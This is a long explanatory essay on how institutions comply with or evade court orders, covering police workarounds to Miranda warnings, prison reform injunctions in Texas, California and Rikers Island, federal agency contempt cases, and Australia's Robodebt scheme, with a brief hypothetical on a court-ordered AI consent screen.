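In *Adapting to Miranda* (1999), Leo and Welsh White, a law professor, described how officers had learned to give every required word of the warnings while still encouraging suspects to talk. An officer might chat with the suspect to build rapport, then present the warnings as paperwork to get out of the way. Or he might say that he would love to hear the suspect's side of the story but could not until the suspect agreed to talk.

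Other officers kept questioning people who had already asked for a lawyer, a practice known as questioning "outside *Miranda*". Statements taken in breach of *Miranda* were generally excluded at trial, but in *Harris v. New York* (1971) the Supreme Court had let prosecutors use one to contradict a defendant who testified. Such a statement might also lead police to other evidence. An officer whose suspect had refused to talk therefore had little to lose by continuing, and some police trainers in California taught the technique.

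A third method was to give the warnings only after the suspect had confessed. Patrice Seibert's disabled son had died in his sleep, and she feared that the authorities would accuse her of neglect. She was present when her other sons and their friends planned to burn the family's mobile home to conceal how he died, and the fire killed a teenager who was living there. A Missouri officer questioned her for 30 to 40 minutes without warnings and got a confession. After a 20-minute break, he gave the warnings, obtained a signed waiver and had her repeat the confession. He testified that an instructor had taught him this method.

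The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in 2000 that the Constitution requires the warnings, and in *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004) it excluded the second confession by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, would have excluded such confessions only when the police used the two steps deliberately. Lower courts have mostly followed his approach, so the outcome often depends on what the officer intended, and few officers will describe their intentions as frankly as this one did.

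The main opinion in *Seibert* observed that warnings followed by a waiver had generally produced "a virtual ticket of admissibility". A defendant who has signed a waiver will struggle to persuade a judge that he was forced to talk. For *Mourning Miranda* (2008), Berkeley law professor Charles Weisselberg reviewed police training materials and research on how well suspects understand the warnings. He concluded that the system of warnings and waivers no longer protected suspects from the pressure that had worried the Court in 1966.

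Police adopted the warning card but kept pressuring suspects to confess. Reading the card takes less than a minute, and a signed form proves that the officer did it. Giving up the pressure would have meant fewer confessions, and no form would have shown whether the police had given it up. This did not require much bad faith. The New Haven detectives saw the warnings as an artificial interruption of their work and could not understand why nudging an almost willing man to confess should count as coercion.

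When a judge excluded a confession, the penalty also fell on the prosecutor rather than the detectives who had obtained it. A police department can record a crime as solved once it has made an arrest, whatever happens at trial, and the New Haven detectives expected their superiors to judge them by the share of crimes recorded as solved. Some told the students that they would let the judge figure it out, since "he gets paid for it".

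### A notice and a consent screen

Suppose a court orders an AI company to show users a notice that its chatbot is a machine and can be wrong, and to get their consent before training models on their conversations. What follows is inference from the police research, because an AI company is a different kind of organisation and using a chatbot is much less frightening than being questioned by police.

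The company would probably show the notice, since doing so would cost little and its logs would prove that the notice had appeared. But if people were coming to harm because the chatbot spoke with great confidence or acted like a close friend, a line of grey text under the message box would not change that, and the company might be reluctant to change behaviour that keeps people using the product. The closest parallel is the detective who finished the warnings and went straight back to his friendly voice. The notice could also help the company in later lawsuits, much as a signed waiver helps the police. A judge who wanted more would have to order changes to the chatbot's behaviour or require the company to test whether users had understood the notice.

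A company could undermine the consent screen in other ways. It could collect conversations first and ask afterwards, as the Missouri officer did. It could tell users that the product works much better if they agree, or ask those who refused again every few weeks until they gave in. It could also respect a refusal for training but keep using the conversations for a purpose the order did not mention. Apple did something similar after a court told it to let apps link to outside payment pages. It added screens that discouraged people from using the links.

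The New Haven figures show that the warnings improved within weeks, but the detectives went on questioning people who wanted to stop. This suggests that a judge who checks only that a consent screen appears could miss the same kind of failure. It would be more useful to trace the data of users who clicked "no" and see whether the company had stopped using it.

Some differences make the company easier to supervise than a police force. Chatbot users can leave, so they usually face less pressure than suspects in custody. Companies also routinely test several versions of a screen to see which one more people accept. These tests can help a company wear down refusals, but they also leave records that a judge can demand. The New Haven police had no similar records.

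A court could also copy the *Miranda* remedy by barring the company from using any conversation it had collected without valid consent. This would take away the gain from cheating, as exclusion is supposed to do, but it would be much harder to enforce. A defendant knows that he confessed, and his lawyer can ask the judge to exclude the confession before trial, while a user will probably never find out that their conversation ended up in a training set.

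## What did prison litigation show about supervising a whole institution?

A judge cannot fix a violent, overcrowded prison with a ruling on a single incident, such as throwing out a confession from one interrogation, because the causes lie in the prison's budget, its staffing and the habits of its guards. In the late 1960s, federal judges in the United States therefore began issuing structural injunctions against whole prison systems. These resembled the orders governing many Southern school districts but reached much further into daily management.

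### Texas, 1972 to 2002

In 1972 David Ruiz, a Texas prisoner, sent a federal court a handwritten complaint about his treatment. Judge William Wayne Justice combined it with other prisoners' complaints, and *Ruiz v. Estelle* grew to cover the whole state prison system. The state held the plaintiffs in custody, and its officials used that control against them. Justice issued three orders in 1974 and 1975 to protect the plaintiffs from harassment and let them see their lawyers. An appeals court upheld the last order in 1977 on evidence of threats, coercion and punishment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ruiz v. Estelle*. The state also fought a six-year procedural battle to delay the case, according to an abstract in the federal criminal justice library NCJRS (1987). The trial began in October 1978, and Tarlton Law Library's *Prison Reform* records that it lasted a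 year and included 349 witnesses.

In December 1980 Justice ruled that conditions across the system amounted to cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. Prisoners slept two or three to a small cell, and some on floors. Texas employed so few guards that it relied on "building tenders", favoured prisoners who kept order in the cell blocks, often by beating people. State law had banned the practice since 1973, and prison officials denied that the tenders had any such power.

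The decree of April 1981 required the state to relieve overcrowding, hire more guards and support staff, provide adequate health care and meet state health and safety standards. Judge Justice also appointed a lawyer, Vincent Nathan, as special master, an officer who investigates, holds hearings, makes findings of fact and recommends next steps to the judge. Nathan put his own monitors inside the prisons. When they reported that building tenders were still running cell blocks, the department disputed the finding, then agreed in 1982 to end the system. The same year, an appeals court upheld the main ruling but struck out some of the most ambitious terms, including a single cell for every prisoner.

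*An Appeal to Justice* (1989), by the sociologists Ben Crouch and James Marquart, describes what happened inside Texas prisons during the reform. Marquart had worked as a guard in one of them while he studied it. The old system was brutal but kept order, and the state dismantled it before it had enough trained guards to take over. Many guards, unsure what force they could now use, stepped back. Gangs gained power, and prisoners killed 52 other prisoners in 1984 and 1985. The killings fell after officials locked suspected gang members in their cells in late 1985. Crouch and Marquart saw the violence as a stage in the reform and thought the prisons ended up safer and more lawful than before. That judgement seems fair, but a judge who had phased the changes differently might have avoided some of the violence.

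Even then the state fell short. On 31 December 1986 Justice held Texas officials in civil contempt and threatened fines of more than $800,000 a day. The reforms at issue were based on the state's own agreements, as his opinion in *Ruiz v. McCotter* (1986) notes. The incoming governor, Bill Clements, promised to comply, and the state stepped up its building and hiring. Some officials had wanted the reforms all along, and the court order gave them political cover. Bob Bullock, who ran the state's finances, wrote to the judge that Texas officials should have done the job themselves long ago, according to UT News' *Transforming the Texas Prison System* (2010).

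The decree limited how many people Texas could hold in its existing prisons, and the state responded mainly by building more. According to Texas Politics, a University of Texas site, the state had eighteen prisons with about 25,000 inmates at the time of the trial and later added 89 units to hold a population that passed 140,000. Most of that growth would have come anyway from a growing state and longer sentences, but the ruling against overcrowding did nothing to slow it.

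### How judges came to run prisons in so many states

Until the 1960s federal judges followed a "hands-off" doctrine and left prisons to the people who ran them. *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998), by Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin, traces the change to Arkansas, where armed prisoners guarded other prisoners and staff whipped men who worked too slowly in the fields. A judge there first limited the whippings and in 1970 declared the whole system unconstitutional. By the mid-1990s courts had found unconstitutional conditions in prisons in 48 of 53 American jurisdictions (the states plus places such as Puerto Rico).

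The words "cruel and unusual punishments" don't specify how many square feet a cell needs or how many nurses a prison should employ. Feeley and Rubin argue that judges were making policy, much as an agency would. Judges borrowed standards from the Federal Bureau of Prisons and the professional association of prison managers, and they copied from each other's orders. This helps explain why judges across the country, with no training in prison management, required much the same things. The outside standards also gave judges a firmer basis for their orders than their own opinions, as HEW's guidelines had in the desegregation cases.

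In *Civil Rights Injunctions over Time* (2006), the law professor Margo Schlanger used government censuses of prisons and jails to show that court orders stayed common until the mid-1990s. Many scholars had assumed that the big decrees faded out by the 1980s. Judges had, however, begun to narrow their orders before Congress required it. Early orders often covered everything from the kitchens to the law library, while later ones dealt with fewer subjects and rested on closer proof that a particular practice was causing a particular harm.

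### What happened to deaths, budgets and prison numbers

Texas is one state, and its prisons might have improved without a judge. Boylan and Mocan (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform*, used state data from 1951 to 2006 to study what changed when a federal court condemned a state's prison crowding and when it later released the state. The orders were associated with lower inmate death rates, fewer prisoners per capita and higher spending per inmate. Boylan, in *The Cost of Prison Reform*, found that the states that came under orders had been spending about 72% as much per inmate as the others.

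That starting point calls for some caution, because a state that spends unusually little may return towards the average without a court order. Including releases from court supervision helps, because it allows a comparison of the same state with and without a judge. The finding on deaths is the best evidence that structural injunctions achieved their purpose.

The working-paper version, Boylan and Mocan (2009), found that states covered the extra prison costs by cutting welfare and did not restore the money after court supervision ended. The poor families who lost that money had no lawyer in the prison cases.

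A second study, Guetzkow and Schoon's *If You Build It, They Will Fill It*, reached a much less favorable result. It joined records of overcrowding lawsuits to state data for 1971 to 1996 on admissions, releases, spending on prison capacity, crowding and incarceration rates. The lawsuits had no detectable effect on admissions or releases, and they did not reduce crowding. They did increase spending on capacity, and incarceration rates rose. Because the number of prisoners can rise only if people enter faster than they leave, the lawsuits must have changed admissions, releases or both by too little for the data to show. Officials responded to complaints about crowding by spending more on capacity rather than locking up fewer people.

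The two studies disagree about prison populations. Steven Levitt, an economist, reported in 1996 that prison populations grew more slowly in states that lost overcrowding suits, which is closer to Boylan and Mocan's finding. Part of the explanation may be that Guetzkow and Schoon measured lawsuits, while Boylan and Mocan measured court orders and followed them for another ten years. This is a guess, but a lawsuit could lead a legislature to build more prisons before any judge has ruled, and a judge's cap could then limit the number of prisoners. The evidence is stronger that court pressure made states spend more on prisons, though it is less clear whether the money went to better conditions or more beds.

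Local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial, are less able to expand quickly. Boylan (2025), in *How Court Mitigation of Jail Overcrowding Affects Homicides*, found that orders from 1970 to 1988 cut jail populations by 21%, while homicide rates outside the jails rose by 15%. Boylan concludes that such orders may be an ineffective way to reform jails. Officials did what the orders required, but people who had no part in the cases were harmed.

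### The 1996 law that made orders easier to end

Many state officials thought the judges had gone too far, and Congress agreed. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 (PLRA) requires an order about prison conditions to be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation, and be the least intrusive way of correcting it. The judge has to find that the order meets these requirements even when both sides have agreed to the terms. Before the Act, a state could settle a case by promising much more than the Constitution required, and a later governor would be bound by the promise.

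The Act also lets officials ask to end a court order two years after it is granted, and the judge must end it unless there is proof of a "current and ongoing" violation. The prisoners' lawyers therefore have to prove their case again with fresh evidence, possibly decades after the trial. If the judge takes more than 30 days to decide (90 with good reason), the order stops operating until the ruling, whereas before 1996 it stayed in force during the delay. Congress also made special masters harder to use, and only a panel of three judges can now order a state to reduce its prison population.

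Texas tried to use the PLRA immediately. In March 1996 it had already asked the court to end the final judgment it agreed to in 1992, while prisoners were still writing to the judge with complaints. In 1999 Judge Justice held that parts of the PLRA were unconstitutional and that Texas still allowed serious brutality in its prisons. An appeals court reversed him on the law in 2001, and his supervision ended in 2002. Older decrees on single subjects were challenged in the same way. The Clearinghouse's *Guajardo v. Estelle* notes that Texas moved in 1997 to end a 1983 decree on prisoners' mail.

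Schlanger later found that the number of facilities under court order fell after the Act. The PLRA also requires prisoners to exhaust the prison's own complaints process before suing and limits what their lawyers can earn, so prisoners were soon filing federal civil rights suits at less than half the 1995 rate. Some of the orders that ended were no longer needed. Others probably ended because nobody could afford to prove the case twice, and the number of orders doesn't show how many ended for each reason.

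### California's population cap and its missing psychiatrists

California's prison cases show that strong orders could survive the PLRA when conditions were bad enough. By the mid-2000s the state held almost twice as many prisoners as its prisons were built for. Prisoners had sued over mental health care in 1990 and medical care in 2001. In 2005 a judge decided to hand medical care to a receiver, after finding that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days.

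In 2009 a three-judge panel ordered California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years, and the Supreme Court upheld the order five to four in *Brown v. Plata* (2011). The state complied without a mass release. The legislature sent people convicted of lesser crimes to county jails instead of state prisons, and voters reduced some sentences in 2014. California met the target early in 2015, after asking for more time and getting two extra years.

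The mental health case, *Coleman v. Newsom*, has gone far worse. It covers more than 34,000 prisoners with serious mental illness, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Contempt Finding Against State*, a page by the prisoners' law firm, RBGG. In 2017, Judge Kimberly Mueller set a deadline for the state to fill most of its vacant posts for psychiatrists and other clinicians, and the state missed it. She let fines build up from April 2023, and in June 2024 she held top prison officials in civil contempt and ordered the state to pay $112 million, as KFF Health News reported in *US Judge Finds California in Contempt Over Prison Mental Health Staffing*.

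The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in March 2025 but threw out the part of the fines that exceeded what California saved each month in salaries by leaving the posts empty, and sent the case back for a new calculation (Smith 2025, *Coleman v. Newsom*). Courthouse News quotes the court's concern that Mueller had not explained the size of the fines. A fine capped at the savings can cancel the state's gain from failing to hire, but it can't leave the state worse off. Within weeks, Mueller had moved towards a receiver for mental health care. San Quentin News' *Feds take over CDCR's mental health services* reported that her nominee was Colette Peters, a former head of the federal Bureau of Prisons.

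California met the prison population target but failed on staffing, although the same courts and largely the same officials were involved in both. The population order set a single number that anyone could check every week, and the legislature could reach it by changing who went to prison. Hiring psychiatrists for remote prisons depended on pay, the labour market and hundreds of managers. The state may also have cared less about staffing because voters could not see the vacancies.

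### Ten years of monitoring at Rikers Island

The best-documented recent failure is in New York City's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. A federal judge wrote in 1974 that conditions there "would shock the conscience of any citizen who knew of them". *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager* (Swain, 2025) describes the current case, which began in 2012 and is the sixth class action over excessive force by guards. In 2015 the city signed a consent decree with hundreds of provisions and accepted a monitor, Steve Martin.

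Martin's team filed more than 50 reports and made over 700 recommendations, and the city kept agreeing with them. It consented to further orders in 2020 and twice in 2021, helped write an "action plan" in 2022, and consented to most of another set of orders in 2023. Yet by November 2024 the jails were more violent than when the decree began. That month Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions, on facts its lawyers had barely disputed.

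Swain blames a cycle in which managers launched a plan, dropped it and started another, while commissioners came and went. Most of the city's initiatives were revised policies, memos or messages read aloud at roll call, which some staff did not attend. Like the New Haven detectives' warning cards, a new policy is easy to show a monitor, but it does not ensure that posts are staffed.

Martin also depended on the department for his information, as any monitor of a technology company would depend on its engineers. In 2023 the department did not properly report serious injuries and deaths to him. That November it opened a special unit for prisoners suspected of setting fires, and Martin's team learned of it the next day from an anonymous source. The unit closed in less than 24 hours. Swain found the city in contempt over the episode. The city cleared that finding by taking the steps she ordered,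 but the violence continued.

When Swain considered stronger remedies, she rejected fines. The city was already paying large sums to injured prisoners, $37.2 million in the 2022 fiscal year alone, and had not changed. Any fines would also have come from taxpayers. She thought jailing officials would do little to fix the jails, either. Within a year of each other, two federal judges took opposite views on fining a government over its prisons.

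Swain chose what was in effect a receiver, a "remediation manager" who answers only to her. Judges decide whether to appoint a receiver using a seven-factor test from the California medical case, and give the most weight to whether people face grave harm and whether milder measures have failed. Swain declined to say whether the city had acted in bad faith, which is one of the factors, and found that the other six favoured a receiver. The city had proposed giving the job to its own commissioner, whom Martin had praised. Swain refused because the commissioner would still have reported to the mayor on everything else.

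The manager can rewrite policies, discipline guards, hire and deploy staff, take over the commissioner's part in union negotiations on these subjects, and ask the judge to waive laws that get in the way. Because of the PLRA, Swain certifies each power separately as narrow and necessary. The city argued that the Act entitled it to get its authority back almost as soon as it complied. In her *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025), Swain answered that the city had a long record of slipping back. She required two successive six-month periods of substantial compliance before it could regain that authority, down from the three she had originally asked for. The order also extended the target for compliance from three years to seven.

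Nicholas Deml, who had run Vermont's prisons, took office in February 2026. Prisoners set 130 fires and had 2,978 fights between January and May, according to the Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026). The plan also describes an officer shrugging in a unit full of smoke, and it estimates that compliance will take years. Reform looked promising for a time, with support from both the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and his commissioner, Stanley Richards. Then in September Martin accused the department of trying to "evade transparency", according to Kost's *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (2026).

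The Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), filed on 30 September, found that the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases may have worsened. The department could not reliably say where all its staff were assigned. Lau (2026) reported in the *Amsterdam News* that in early December Martin was still warning of an "ongoing risk of harm". Ten months is too short to judge a manager with a seven-year target, but it does show that willing leaders, which Rikers had lacked for much of the decade, do not bring quick results. The mayor now plans to close Rikers by 2032, according to Scripps News' *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail* (2026).

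### How long it took

| Case | Start | Outcome by December 2026 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas prisons | Suit in 1972, ruling in 1980 | Supervision ended in 2002 | 30 |
| California mental health care | Suit in 1990 | Unfinished, with contempt in 2024 and a receiver nominated in 2025 | 36 so far |
| California prison population | Order in 2009, upheld in 2011 | Target met in 2015 | 6 |
| New York City jails | Suit in 2012, decree in 2015 | Unfinished, with an outside manager since 2026 | 14 so far |

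The end of supervision is a poor measure of success, because supervision in Texas ended through a change in the law as well as through reform. The longest cases involve the worst institutions, so the table is weak evidence of how a typical order turns out.

### Should judges be doing this at all?

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, compared some problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand moves all the others. He called them polycentric and thought courts unsuited to them, because a judge hears only the people in the case. The welfare cuts and the homicides that followed jail orders are examples of such effects, and Martin uses Fuller's word for Rikers. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Brown v. Plata*, called the California order "perhaps the most radical injunction" in the country's history and objected that such orders turn judges into administrators of institutions they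 do not understand. The orders also let unelected federal judges decide how a state spends its money.

Defenders reply that the judges stepped in only after officials had long failed to act. Texas had years to get rid of building tenders, which its own law forbade. New York agreed that its jails were unconstitutional and then had nine years, with expert help, to fix them before the contempt finding. Prisoners have little chance of winning reform through elections, since many cannot vote and few politicians gain by spending money on them. Feeley and Rubin add that making policy is a normal part of what courts do in a modern state, a bolder claim that Scalia would have rejected.

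The reply is a good defence of judges' decisions to step in. Anyone who argues that judges manage badly has to say who would manage better, and in these cases the alternative was to leave the people who had already failed in charge. The reply is a weaker defence of everything judges did afterwards. The Texas decree helped to create a power vacuum that the judge had not planned for, and the jails at Rikers were more dangerous after a decade of orders than before.

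Appointing a receiver partly answers the complaint about competence, because the judge hires someone who has run prisons. Deml's staff also includes four career corrections experts, each with decades of experience outside New York. But a receiver doesn't address the complaint about legitimacy, because New Yorkers can vote Mayor Mamdani out, while only Judge Swain can remove Deml.

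## Do government agencies obey court orders, including orders about their automated systems?

In the prison cases, one federal judge fined California and another took away much of New York City's control over its jails. A US federal agency is better able to resist such penalties than a state or city. The marshals who would arrest its officials or collect fines from them work for the same government, and the agency can argue that no money may leave the Treasury without Congress's approval.

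Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, examined what happens when a federal agency loses a lawsuit and then fails to do what the judge ordered. Legal scholars had mostly assumed that agencies would obey. Higher courts write little about these disputes, so he and his assistants also searched trial court opinions and docket sheets (lists of everything filed in a case). They found that since about 1990, contempt proceedings had begun against a federal agency or official roughly once a week. They located 82 cases in which a judge then made a contempt finding.

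### Contempt findings without penalties

Agencies most often fall short when a judge orders them to do something rather than to stop doing something. An agency that must write a pollution rule by June needs staff, money and scientific evidence, and it may have to neglect other legal duties to meet the deadline. The judge can rarely check whether its excuses are true, and often grants more time. One judge, who remarked that there was almost always stonewalling in such cases, spent six years revising his orders before the federal health department gave Medicare patients clear notices when it denied them benefits.

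Judges tried to fine an agency in 13 of the cases that Parrillo found. Higher courts and other judicial bodies blocked ten of the fines, and the three that stood were tiny. One of the ten would have cost the Army Corps of Engineers $500,000 a day, about 4% of its daily budget. Judges jailed an official or credibly threatened to do so in four cases, and a higher court stepped in once. Judges tried to fine officials personally in nine cases, and four of those fines stood. The agency would very probably reimburse a fined official, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance*, which summarizes an earlier draft of Parrillo's article.

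The government argues that sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue it without its consent, protects agencies from contempt fines. Higher courts have avoided deciding whether that is right, usually by finding a narrow reason to cancel the fine, sometimes with only hours to spare. A trial judge can therefore still threaten an agency with a fine, and its lawyers cannot be completely sure that the agency won't have to pay.

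In 43 of the 82 cases, the judge either imposed no penalty or only made the agency pay the legal costs its disobedience had caused. The largest such payment, in a lawsuit over the Interior Department's handling of Native Americans' trust accounts, was about $625,000, less than one ten-thousandth of the department's annual budget.

### Why officials usually obeyed anyway

Agencies still worked hard to avoid contempt. In 1985 the Environmental Law Institute, a research group, reported that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the threat of contempt "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not ...".

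Parrillo attributes this to shame. Senior officials spend their careers among lawyers, congressional staff, lobbyists and journalists, nearly all of whom believe officials should obey courts, and a contempt finding publicly identifies someone who did not. In 1978 a judge held Attorney General Griffin Bell in contempt for refusing to hand over files on FBI informants. The finding carried no penalty, but it made the front page of the *Washington Post*, and Bell complained that it would make his job harder. In 2002 a judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt over the trust accounts, and she hired a private lawyer to appeal in her own name alongside the department's appeal. For more than a year, department staff set aside a plan to check the accounts by statistical sampling because the same judge had called the idea contemptuous.

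Government lawyers also influence whether agencies comply. Most agencies depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court, and its litigators are mainly career staff who will face the same judges under the next president. These litigators have reason to protect their reputations with those judges, and an agency that cares less about its own reputation cannot fire them for it.

Parrillo has strong evidence that fines against agencies almost never stand, because he counted them, but his evidence that shame makes agencies obey is weaker. Some of it comes from judges who wrote that an agency gave in when threatened with contempt. More comes from interviews that Robert Hume, who studies judicial review, held with about 35 current and former agency officials. They all told him that they obeyed the letter of court orders, but few officials would admit otherwise to a researcher. Agencies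 may also give in because a contempt fight uses up staff time, or because they expect the judge to set tighter deadlines. Norton's case is harder to explain without shame, since the judge had not fined her or threatened her with jail.

Officials may also care more about some other group's opinion than about the lawyers'. In 1984 a judge gave EPA 90 days to issue final limits on radioactive emissions. The agency's panel of outside scientists then reported that the proposed limits had no scientific basis, and EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, withdrew them. The judge called him a "scofflaw", held him in contempt and gave EPA 30 more days. In January 1985 EPA issued limits that were higher than what the industry was already emitting, so no company had to cut its emissions. This satisfied the order, because the law required the agency only to act by a deadline. Environmental groups had to file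 a new lawsuit to challenge the weak limits.

This is a clear case of formal compliance, though Ruckelshaus had better motives than most school boards and may well have been right that the science was not ready. The judge could enforce the deadline but had no power in that lawsuit to decide what the rule should say.

### Keeping the policy after losing the case

An agency can more easily get around a court order that blocks one decision without forbidding a similar one. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and in May the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied drilling rigs, sued Interior Secretary Ken Salazar. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman barred the department from enforcing the suspension. On 12 July Salazar withdrew it and issued a new one with much the same effect and a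 longer explanation. The new suspension lasted until October.

Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 and ordered it to pay legal fees. An appeals court reversed him two to one. The majority held that his injunction, which barred the department from enforcing the May suspension, did not clearly forbid a new one.

The department had a fair argument. An agency that loses because it explained a decision badly is usually free to decide again with better reasons, and judges expect it to. But Hornbeck's court victory gave it only twenty days of relief. To prevent this, Feldman would have had to describe the conduct he was forbidding, regardless of which document authorized it. If a judge barred one named version of a company's product, the company could release the next version and make the same argument as the department.

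Specific wording also matters in Supreme Court decisions. James Spriggs, a political scientist, studied how federal agencies responded to those decisions and reported in 1997 that they never openly defied or evaded one. Parrillo cautions that the Supreme Court has extraordinary prestige and hears only a tiny share of the lawsuits against agencies. Spriggs also found that agencies changed their policies more when the Court's opinion was specific, and that the amount of change also depended on the support of outside groups, which file briefs in such cases, and on the agency's own policy preferences. In his view, an agency has an advantage because it knows its field and controls the details, and the Court can limit that advantage by spelling out what it wants.

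These studies look mainly at senior officials and formal policies. Simon Halliday studied the staff who make everyday decisions. For a 2004 book, he observed the homelessness departments of three English councils that had often faced judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. Repeatedly losing in court had not made their decisions reliably lawful. Some officers did not know the law well, some worried more about applicants cheating, and tight budgets pushed them to refuse people. Some had learned to write refusal letters that would stand up in court.

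Varda Bondy, Lucinda Platt and Maurice Sunkin reported more encouraging results in 2015. They followed up judicial review cases in England and Wales to test the common complaint that winning is pointless because the public body will make the same decision again with better paperwork. Most of the claimants who won gained something tangible, and some public bodies also changed their policies. The study relied heavily on reports from solicitors, who may be inclined to see the cases they won as worthwhile.

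Both findings can be true. An office will probably give a proper decision to someone who has won in court and whose lawyer is watching, but go on treating the next applicant as it did before.

### The record since 2025

Parrillo warned that shame would lose its force if officials stopped seeing disobedience as rare, or if each party's supporters dismissed every finding against their own side. Both have come closer to happening during Donald Trump's second term.

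*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), an Associated Press review, counted 31 policy lawsuits in which judges found that the second Trump administration had violated court orders during its first 15 months. That was about one in eight of the policy lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Judges had also found more than 250 violations in individual immigration cases. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations over the full term of any other recent administration. The 31 lawsuits can't be compared directly with Parrillo's 82, because a judge can rule that an agency has broken an order without holding it in contempt.

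Later counts are higher. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), updated through June 2026, lists 34 cases in which courts raised concerns about noncompliance. It adds at least 740 habeas cases, in which detained immigrants ask a judge to rule that the government is holding them unlawfully. The legal site Lawfare keeps its own list. Pompilio, in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, explains that a person checks every case, that a case counts once however many orders the government broke, and that the list leaves out cases in which the judge was merely angry. The list does include trivial breaches. Lawfare reported in April that the breaches on the list range from papers filed slightly late to deportations that a judge had forbidden.

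Some violations look deliberate. Judge William Smith, a George W. Bush appointee, barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster money conditional on states' help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition on some grants and added that the condition would apply only if a higher court overturned the order. Smith called this "ham-handed". Other violations look more like carelessness. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 19-year-old asylum seeker whom the government deported to El Salvador in breach of three court orders. Officials blamed "communication errors" and said they had learned of the deportation from an email from opposing lawyers. The judge held the government in contempt for the second time in the same lawsuit and ordered it to bring him back if he wanted to return.

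One reason for the change is that disobedience has often succeeded. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or did both. Thanawala quotes a conservative lawyer, Will Chamberlain, who says that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Their record on appeal is a fair point against some of the judges, but it does not excuse disobeying an order while the appeal is pending. The higher courts' decisions still give other officials a reason to expect a favorable ruling if they disobey.

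Criminal contempt proceedings have moved very slowly. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to hand over groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but the flights went ahead. Just Security recounts that he spent about a year trying to find out who was responsible, until two of three appeals judges told him to stop in April 2026. The full appeals court reheard the matter on 29 September, eighteen months after the order. Its judges seemed sceptical of the government's case, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026), but gave no sign of when they would rule.

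Shame still works to some extent. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet*, an opinion piece that favours much tougher use of contempt, concedes that the administration has obeyed many orders, for example by releasing withheld federal funds and pulling the National Guard out of several cities. The piece argues that officials defy judges mostly in immigration cases, which are too numerous and too individual to attract attention. This fits Parrillo's theory quite well, since shaming officials requires people to notice their defiance.

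Judges in Minnesota tried to make Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) obey their orders. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge there, ordered ICE's acting head, Todd Lyons, to come to court and explain why a man was still in detention despite an order to release him. ICE released the man, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. He then published a list of nearly 100 orders that ICE had broken, which he thought was almost certainly an undercount, according to Reason (2026). Another Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer $500 for each day that a released detainee went without his documents. Just Security recommends both of Schiltz's methods, calling senior officials to testify and publishing the number of broken orders. The summons worked for one man, but a judge cannot summon the head of an agency in each of several hundred cases.

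Parrillo's argument still holds, but more narrowly. A contempt finding without penalties deters officials who want the respect of judges and lawyers and expect the finding to become public. It is much less of a threat to officials whose superiors publicly attack judges and whose cases nobody reports.

### Robodebt and the limits of winning one case

A court order that covers one detainee does not protect the next. Likewise, an order about one person's automated decision does not protect others unless the court finds the system's rule unlawful.

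Robodebt, the Australian government's debt-recovery scheme, shows how long an agency can continue in this way. From 2015 the scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. The tax records gave income for a whole year, so the system spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who had worked all summer and then honestly claimed benefits during term would appear to have earned income all year. The department sent such people a debt notice and left them to prove it wrong, often with payslips several years old. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

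In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year. The tribunal could set aside only the debt of the person who had appealed. The department accepted each ruling but kept sending notices based on averaging to everyone else. Decisions at Carney's level were unpublished, and the department did not appeal to a level where rulings were public, so most people with a Robodebt had no way of learning about his decisions.

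Legal aid lawyers then went to the Federal Court. The department wiped out the debt of their first client, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on it. The government had taken the tax refund of their second client, Deanna Amato. This time the government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared that her debt had no lawful basis. A week earlier the government had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

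The department had continued the scheme for 32 months after Carney's first ruling. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. It agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

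Strictly speaking, the department never disobeyed an order, because each tribunal ruling concerned one person. New Kent County's school board benefited in the same way when each family had to apply separately to move a child. In the Federal Court, however, the government risked a published judgment on the method itself, and it gave up the method before the judge could rule.

### Arkansas, the Netherlands and the grants sorted by ChatGPT

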